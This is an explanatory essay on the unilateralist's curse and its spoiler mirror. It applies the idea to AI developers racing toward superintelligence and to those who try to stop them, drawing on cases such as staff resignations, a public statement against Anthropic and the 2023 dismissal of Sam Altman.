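# Who is the unilateral actor when AI developers race and critics try to stop them?

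## The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

The unilateralist's curse is a statistical effect that arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Even if all the members mean well, when each relies on their own judgement, harmful actions will be taken too often, because one person who overrates an action is enough to make it happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled the effect mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and proposed a rule for avoiding it.

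In one of their examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation weighs the benefits and risks separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth concludes that the benefits are larger and goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls by almost one degree. No nation is selfish or careless, but the outcome depends on the most favourable of twenty estimates, which is likely to be too favourable.

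The paper also gives historical examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his co-authors do not say whether publishing it was a mistake.

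### The model

Suppose that N actors are considering the same step, and that its true value to the world is V. V is positive if the step does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each actor sees V plus a random error, and takes the step if the resulting estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, an actor correctly refrains as long as the error does not exceed −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N actors refrain with probability F(−V)^N, and so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

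1 − F(−V)^N

Now suppose V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor takes the harmful step about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty, the number of nations in the aerosol example. Each actor is still right 84% of the time, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises with the number of actors.

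Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in a footnote to an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that good steps do not suffer in the same way. If V = +1 and there are five actors, the step is missed only if all five underrate it, a probability of about one in ten thousand. Adding actors therefore makes missed opportunities rarer and harmful steps more common.

The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, which is the tendency of the winning bidder to overpay when the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody is sure how much. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described it. They noticed that the drilling sites they won usually held less oil than they had expected (Thaler and Imas, 2025, *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*). The company won where its geologists were unusually optimistic, so the sites it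 won were not a fair sample of the sites it bid on.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. A group can be pessimistic on average and still produce an outcome that only its optimists would endorse. Unlike bidders, who want a bargain, the actors in the model of the unilateralist's curse want what is best for everyone.

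### When any one actor can block

When a step needs everyone's cooperation, any one member of the group can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it has the same structure. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), an addendum to the original work, describes spoiling as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic actor decides under a rule of unanimity.

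Bostrom and colleagues call the spoiler case "formally equivalent" to the original, with the sign reversed, and the probabilities are the same. Suppose a step is good (V = +1) and each of five actors can veto it. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. A harmful step (V = −1) goes through only if all five wrongly judge it beneficial, and the chance of that is again about one in ten thousand.

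| Number of actors | Chance of the error that one actor can cause alone (taking a harmful step, or blocking a good one) | Chance of the error that requires everyone to be wrong (missing a good step, or letting a harmful one through) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 97% | practically 0 |

In the model, a group acts too often when any one member can act alone and too rarely when any one member can block action, so the model does not support caution in general.

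The paper's main real-world example of spoiling is the United Nations Security Council. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a non-procedural resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can each defeat it by voting against it. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports that an American draft on that disputed territory won eleven votes on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it.

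Whether such a veto is an instance of the curse depends on why the member cast it. The model describes actors who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests instead, but they add that governments commonly defend vetoes by appealing to the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

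A veto does not necessarily keep things as they are, although the model treats "the step does not happen" as a fixed point with a value of zero. In the Western Sahara vote, the American draft would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission, according to Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Russia's draft, which would have extended the existing mission for a year, then got only three votes. With neither draft adopted, the mission's mandate was due to expire the following day.

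### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to undertake or block a project alone, to the point where the group as a whole no longer does either too often. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that a would-be blocker should therefore revise their estimate of the project's benefit upwards, just as a would-be actor should revise it downwards.

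The paper describes three ways of complying. The most obvious is deliberation, in which the actors pool their evidence and reasoning and perhaps come to agree. This often fails because the actors may not know who the others are, and people who have seen the same facts still disagree. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all, as when scientists must decide whether to publish a method that could help someone build a biological weapon.

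An actor can also adjust their own estimate without talking to anyone. Their decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, which would mean that everyone else has judged the step harmful. The actor should therefore assume that their estimate is the most favourable in the group, and act only if the step still looks good after allowing for that. Rational bidders reason in the same way and bid below their own best estimate for fear of the winner's curse, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) explains in its account of the economist Robert Wilson's work.

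The size of the adjustment depends on the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which the errors are as before and the actors start out believing that V comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. For four actors and a step with V = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone takes the step from 50% to about 9%. It also raises the chance that no one takes a good step with V = +1 from almost zero to about 6%. By symmetry, four actors who each hold a veto should use it only when their estimate is below −1.

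These figures hold only if everyone follows the rule. If three of the four actors apply the higher bar and the fourth still acts on any positive estimate, the chance that the harmful step goes ahead rises to about 21%.

The evidence is mixed on whether people actually reason like this. Thaler reports experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which bidders in small groups made money, but those in groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction when theory predicted a profit of $4.68. Bidders became more aggressive as groups grew, when they should have become more cautious. Auctions are a hard test because more competition also gives bidders a reason to bid higher, whereas someone who only wants the best outcome has no reason to want to be the one who acts. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites more hopeful evidence from later research, which found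 that oil companies bid quite rationally in federal auctions.

The essay's main point is that the 2016 result holds only for actors who naively follow their own estimates. It derives what fully rational actors would do instead. In one of its cases, fifteen researchers each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do good or harm. If they all followed their own judgement, at least one would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they were rational, each researcher who favoured publication would go ahead with a probability of only about 15%, which would reduce the figure to 43%. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong about 2% of the time.

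That comparison favours the remaining route, which is to defer to the group. An actor who defers may still believe that the group is mistaken but does not act on that belief. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the five actors in the original model agree that the tallest of them decides, the chance of taking the harmful step falls from 58% to 16%, since only one estimate now matters. A majority vote lowers it to about 3% and would wrongly reject a good step only 3% of the time. Voting works against both versions of the curse because the middle estimate decides, rather than the highest or the lowest. The paper takes no firm position on who should have a vote.

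Deference can mean obeying existing laws and customs, or building a new procedure where none exists. American microbiologists did the latter in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if scientists each obey their own country's laws, the curse reappears among governments, and the most permissive one decides.

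The best-known objection to the principle is historical, and the paper itself raises it. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so the principle would seem to have required Ellsberg to keep quiet. The same problem arose with Galileo in the 2013 draft. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, answers that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever, and that people who want to prevent a step should argue from its specific harms. Neither side has compared the number of failures with the number of successes, so the historical record does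 not settle much. It does show that the principle can do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone.

### What the model assumes

The unilateralist's curse depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that the actors all want the common good and disagree only about whether the step serves it. If they want different things, one of them may still do something harmful alone, but that is an ordinary conflict of interests, and telling the actor to correct for over-optimism doesn't address it. In a comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, one reader makes this objection to the examples of Ellsberg and Galileo, whose opponents arguably had different aims.

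The actors' errors are also independent, which is why the chance of a mistake climbs so steeply with the number of actors. If all five read the same reports and trust the same experts, they will tend to be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistake would stay at 16%, the same as for one actor. But a vote cannot correct an error that everyone shares. The 2013 draft acknowledges that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and often will not know how many others there are.

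Finally, in the model, the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. That is reasonable for the aerosols, which cool the planet equally whoever releases them, but less so where skill or care affects the result. There, an actor may have grounds for saying "better me than them," a reason for acting that the model leaves out.

### The dispute over AI

Armstrong's 2016 reply argues that institutions often keep the curse in check, and that the curse matters most where they do not: new technologies, weak regulation and small chances of disaster. It names future artificial intelligence as a case of all three. Since then, both sides in the AI debate have used the curse against each other. Critics apply it to developers, the companies and states building the most capable AI systems. They say a developer that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive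 tasks, takes a risk on everyone's behalf because it is the most optimistic. Defenders of the developers apply the curse to interveners: the campaigners, directors, regulators or rival states that try to stop or delay them. They say an intervener who succeeds denies everyone the benefits because it is the most afraid. Both sides are making a restraint argument, which uses the curse to tell the other side to hold back. The principle of conformity applies to both acting and blocking, so it does not by itself favour either side.

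## The case that the developer is the unilateral actor

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and none of them needs the others' permission. If one succeeds and cannot control the result, everyone bears the consequences, including people who thought it too dangerous to try. Critics therefore compare a developer that builds or releases an AI system that could cause a catastrophe to a country that releases sulfate aerosols on its own. The first developer to do so will probably be the one that worries least, partly because it decides sooner that its system is safe and partly because it spends less time on precautions.

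Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each of five developers will launch if it believes the chance is below 5%. Their estimates are independent and typically off by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Each developer then has a 26% chance of wrongly deciding to launch, and there is a 78% chance that at least one will. The lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 3%, less than a third of the true figure. If developers also differ in how much risk they will accept, the one most willing to take risks makes a launch even more likely.

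Developers may also face the decision more than once. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that companies will have to make a series of high-risk decisions as their systems improve, "each time rolling the dice". In the original model, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a harmful step would rise from 58% to 82% with a second round, if the actors' errors in the two rounds are independent.

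### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same structure. "Anyone" covers all the actors who could take the step alone, and "everyone" covers those who suffer the result. Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, because developers cannot choose or check the goals that their systems acquire in training. On this view it makes no difference whether the builder is careful or reckless, so the step has the same value whoever takes it, as the model assumes. A ban would also have to be worldwide, because leaving out even one capable developer would leave the danger in place.

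The title says what happens if someone builds superintelligence, but not why anyone would. The curse is one possible explanation, because one mistaken developer is enough even if most judge the risk correctly. This explanation holds only if opinions vary widely. If the harm were three times the size of a typical error (V = −3), the chance that any of five actors would take the step would be below 1%, because a danger that obvious would almost always deter all of them. Opinions about AI do vary that widely. Yudkowsky and Soares consider catastrophe almost certain, while some serious researchers put the chance at effectively zero, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

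### Saunders's principles

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. After leaving, he proposed eight principles for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do roughly most things a human can. Two of them apply to anyone who takes risks on other people's behalf. The first is that a developer should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority it can for its decision, and at a minimum should involve people with no conflict of interest. The second is that it should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.

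By Saunders's rough numbers, benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify a risky decision, but ten times might, if the developer is confident that its calculations are not wrong by a factor of ten. The justification also depends on the quality of the evidence, which Saunders ranks from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down through safety arguments that the scientific community accepts and extensive testing, to "vibes". Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders suggests that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of this would probably have been too high to go ahead with the first test.

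The tenfold margin works much like the higher threshold that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, since it rules out launches that look good only because the developer's estimate is somewhat too favourable. But under the principle of conformity, would-be blockers should also hold back. Saunders fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because some failures are unrecoverable.

The other principles are mainly about racing. A developer that races because it thinks its victory would be best for the world should decide in advance when it would stop, find out how close its rivals are, and weigh how much worse a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing. It should seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation, and avoid giving power to unaccountable people. Someone who cannot uphold these principles inside an organisation should usually leave.

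Saunders began thinking about them while OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it had rated a "Critical" risk, and a senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After staff objected, OpenAI promised not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough and could overrule the company's safety advisory group, so the decision for the whole company could rest on one person's estimate.

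Saunders expects the first AI catastrophe to happen because someone miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, which is also how the curse works. He therefore criticises a letter that Anthropic wrote about SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law. Anthropic argued for relying on legal liability, partly because sceptics could then "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. Saunders points out that others would share the peril. If every company may act on its own beliefs about a shared risk, the company with the lowest estimate decides how much risk everyone runs.

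### Warnings from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Only his criticism of OpenAI fits the simple form of the selection argument, in which people go ahead because they underestimate the danger.

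Coxon also said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* likewise accuses the companies of acting "unilaterally", without public consent. According to Calcalist, Coxon argued that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). GDN Online reports that he was worried about future systems and called the risk from existing models "low".

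Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. It is more than a hundred times the risk that Saunders thought too high for the first nuclear test, although it covers a decade of work by all developers rather than one launch. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. That is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

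### The November 2026 statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

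*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is close to the unilateralist's curse.

The signatories disagree about whether building superintelligence would be harmful. They include both Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They share a distrust of Anthropic's claim to be the right company to build superintelligence, so the number of signatories is weak evidence about whether a launch would do more harm than good.

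Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic had said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. It pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The Center complains that Anthropic weakened this policy in February. Neither of Anthropic's replies addresses who should decide whether to take the risk.

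### What if the launch is good?

The curse does harm only when the step is a bad one. If superintelligence would bring great benefits at little risk, any one developer's ability to go ahead is an advantage, because the more fearful ones cannot hold everyone back. Some defenders of rapid development add that this is an ordinary disagreement rather than a curse, because developers think extinction is less likely than their critics do, or they give more weight to the benefits.

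The selection argument affects how far outsiders should trust a developer's decision to launch, although it can't show by itself that a launch would be harmful. Suppose that a proposed launch is equally likely to be good (V = +1) or harmful (V = −1), and that developers follow their own estimates. If only one developer could launch, 16% of the launches that went ahead would be harmful. The figure rises to 37% with five developers and 49% with twenty. With twenty, an outsider could infer almost nothing about whether a launch was wise from the fact that someone had decided on it.

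A defender could answer that none of the leading developers is a lone optimist, since they are all pressing ahead. If one of five independent judges favoured a launch and four opposed it, the odds in this example would be about 150 to 1 that the launch was harmful. If all five favoured it, the odds would be overwhelmingly against harm. But AI developers are a poor sample of informed opinion, since people who think the project too dangerous tend not to start AI companies, and some who join them later leave. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of those who spoke up at OpenAI against releasing "Critical" systems have since left.

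This objection weakens the charge. To show that a developer is doing harm, critics need separate evidence about the technology, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The curse supports the narrower claim that a developer's own confidence is not enough reason to proceed.

### Confidence in one's own handling

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AI, which is surprising if the process selects for optimists. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google's leaders would do with the technology. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such power.

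AI companies' employees also don't seem unusually relaxed about the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is higher. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, so they may worry more than their colleagues, but their statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers go ahead because they see little risk.

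The founders all believed they would handle the technology better than others. The model leaves out this reason for acting, but a similar selection effect applies to self-confidence. If ten equally careful teams each estimate, with some error, how much safer they are than the rest, the most confident team will overrate itself by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. That team is also the most likely to start a company. Real teams probably overrate themselves more, since people tend to be biased in their own favour. A team that wants to correct for this should lower its estimate of its own advantage, even if its view of AI in general is accurate.

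Adding a careful developer also does not remove a careless one. In the original model, when a third actor joins two others, the chance that someone takes a harmful step rises from 29% to 40%. A new developer makes the world safer only if its influence on the others, or its lead over them, outweighs the extra chance of a mistake. Anthropic claims that its influence does, which it calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

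How much the founders' confidence matters depends on whether anyone can handle superintelligence well. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can with current methods. If they are right, a developer's belief in its own care is another form of optimism. Marks partly supports them, writing that current techniques can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but cannot be relied on to align them. If care does make a large difference, and someone else will build superintelligence anyway, the best developer has a real argument for going ahead. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), is unsure what is right in that situation, but argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on the task has an even greater duty to try to change the situation.

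Despite this objection, critics can still accuse a developer like Anthropic of acting unilaterally, but its likely error is then trusting itself too much. Evidence that it takes the danger seriously does not show that this trust is justified.

### Profit and ambition

The model also assumes everyone wants the common good, but AI companies stand to make a lot of money. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors. If the main motive is profit or power, the developer has not made an honest mistake.

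The developers' statements suggest that honest over-optimism is not the whole explanation. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for pausing the most advanced AI development, on condition that no competitor took advantage of the pause. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. People who thought the current pace was best for the world would have no reason to ask for this.

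Self-interest does not cancel the curse, however, and can add to it. Suppose a launch has a value of −1 to the world but brings the developer a private gain worth 0.5 on the same scale. The chance that a lone developer goes ahead rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does rises from 58% to 84%. But developers would die in an extinction like everyone else, so they also have a strong selfish reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for a developer who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway.

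The two faults are hard to tell apart in practice, because people easily believe that what benefits them is good for the world. Saunders doubts that even people who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its dangers. He demands that people without a conflict of interest take part in the decision, which would help with both faults.

The objection therefore makes the charge more serious and changes the remedy. A developer that has made an honest mistake may follow advice to discount its own estimate, but one that profits from the risk may ignore that advice, so outsiders need a way to enforce restraint, such as regulation or liability.

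Developers' responses to outside checks give some, though mixed, evidence of which fault they have. Saunders criticises Anthropic for persuading Californian legislators to drop a proposed AI oversight body from SB 1047, but sees some good faith in its willingness to reconsider the amended bill. Anthropic said the body's mandate was too vague and might harm smaller companies, which an honest developer could believe. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores similarly says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory independent audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. These measures may reduce the risk, but OpenAI still decides how much risk to take.

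## The case that the intervener is the unilateral actor

Someone who tries to stop an AI developer can make the same mistake as the developer by acting on a judgment that most others in their position reject. Many people can obstruct an AI company: directors can dismiss its chief executive, employees can leak its secrets or walk out, regulators can open investigations, and campaigners can block its doors. Suppose most of them think a particular launch should go ahead, or that trying to stop it would do more harm than good. The person who tries anyway will probably be the most alarmed of them, and if the attempt succeeds, everyone else loses whatever benefits the launch would have brought. Like the most optimistic developer, that person decides for everyone else without having been chosen to do so.

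Potential interveners also far outnumber developers. Suppose that a launch would be good (V = +1), and that a hundred people could try to stop it, each judging it independently with the same distribution of errors as before. About sixteen of them will wrongly think it harmful. Even if each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, someone will stop the launch about 55% of the time. The same hundred people would stop a harmful launch (V = −1) about 99% of the time. If good and harmful launches were equally common, about 36% of the launches they stopped would have been good.

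### Vetoes and the "bureaucrat's curse"

The writer Zack Davis made the general point in 2020, about censorship rather than AI. People on an internet forum sometimes cited the curse as a reason not to publish something dangerous, and Davis suspected that some of them really wanted to protect an interest group's power. Davis pointed to the original paper's passage on vetoes. An author who publishes a post that other members think is harmful is acting unilaterally. But if a panel reads posts in advance and any one reader can reject them, a reader who rejects a post that the rest of the panel thinks is fine is also acting unilaterally.

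Davis suggested that letting members vote on posts after publication might be enough of a check. If one person wrongly thought it was a good idea to publish someone's home address, a large majority would vote the post down. Commenters answered that voting a post down does not make people forget the address, and that a panel can avoid the problem by voting itself. One added that when only experts can recognise a danger, voting works only if they explain their reasons, which can look much like trying to silence the author.

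Another commenter pointed out that a veto does not always stop the vetoed action. When one country vetoes a United Nations resolution, others can often do what the resolution proposed without the UN's approval. Similarly, when an intervener stops one AI company but its rivals carry on, one of them may still launch. The intervener therefore has less power than in the model to prevent a launch, whether good or bad.

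In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill called the spoiler case, in which everyone has a veto and so the most pessimistic person decides, the "bureaucrat's curse". He was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good, and he thought them generally too cautious. They could block a project without a formal veto. If someone asks colleagues about a plan and one of them objects strongly, going ahead feels irresponsible, even when it would be right. People also tend to criticise projects that go wrong, but they rarely criticise anyone for not starting a project. MacAskill's remedy was to follow the group's middle opinion rather than the most hopeful or the most fearful.

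MacAskill also noticed that the harmful projects people mentioned rarely came from anyone who worried about acting unilaterally. Most were attempts to gain power or the work of people who did not care what others thought. If that is typical, arguments for restraint mainly influence people already inclined to listen, whether they are developers or interveners.

### A blockade of OpenAI's offices

Interveners can also do harm without stopping anything. After a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, a contributor to an effective altruist forum asked why nobody was taking direct action to bring one about. The suggestions, many borrowed from the British climate movement, included pickets, strikes, roadblocks, occupations of AI companies' offices and sabotage of their computing equipment. The disruption was meant to force the public and governments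 to confront the issue.

A critic replied that this was potentially a case of the unilateralist's curse. The critic was referring to the movement of people who worry about AI, though the contributor took the reply to mean that one well-intentioned government might pause and leave AI development to worse ones. Suppose that many people in the movement consider blockading OpenAI's offices, and most decide against it. They fear that its engineers would become hostile to safety work, that opinion would polarise, or that the public would come to associate the cause with killer robots from films. A few disagree and go ahead, and the whole movement suffers. This is the original form of the curse rather than the spoiler case, because the harmful step is the blockade itself. The critic advised consulting a larger group first and listening to its arguments.

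The critic thought this applied less to protests against fossil fuel companies, because experts widely agree that carbon emissions are harmful but not that AI could cause human extinction. There have also been so many climate protests that another is unlikely to set the tone for later ones. And even a badly designed climate policy tends to reduce emissions a little, while a badly designed AI policy might not reduce the danger at all.

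The contributor answered that people can support a moratorium without expecting extinction, and that the risk of bad policy is a reason to demand good policy. They also cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. That figure is weak evidence of agreement among experts, since people who choose to study AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

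In the model, disagreement does make the curse worse. If five campaigners are considering a harmful blockade (V = −1), the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58% with the usual errors, 84% if the errors are twice as large, and 11% if they are half as large. But the relevant disagreement is about whether a blockade would help, not how dangerous AI is. People who are all convinced that AI could kill everyone may still disagree about tactics. The critic's point about earlier protests is therefore more persuasive. Nobody had much experience of direct action against AI companies, so everyone's estimate of its effects was likely to be poor.

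### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known attempt to restrain the head of an AI company came from inside the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity. It later added a commercial arm to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI.

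Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on 17 November. The only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

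Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it became feasible only after several directors left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, with screenshots mostly from Murati. He sent it in a disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He did not check Murati's accounts with the other people involved and said he had not thought to.

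The board consulted few people outside this circle. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board acted in a hurry, without warning the main interested parties, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. According to a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, quoted in Reece (2025), the directors were relying on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive, but felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence had come from her. They did not even tell Murati why they had dismissed Altman, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, and she was soon leading the revolt against them.

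By the evening of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who joined them, and other investors were considering legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the staff complained that the board had never given written evidence for its decision. In their letter, they also accused the board of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces part of the letter.

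Sutskever attributed a remark to that effect to Toner, and testified that he could imagine it being true in extreme circumstances, but that it was not true in these. He also recalled that the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and the other directors were more favourable, but practical obstacles prevented it. On the Monday he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and signed the staff letter. The board agreed to rehire Altman the next day, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

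More of the directors' reasons emerged later. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman had claimed that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Altman had also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, although McCauley had not said so.

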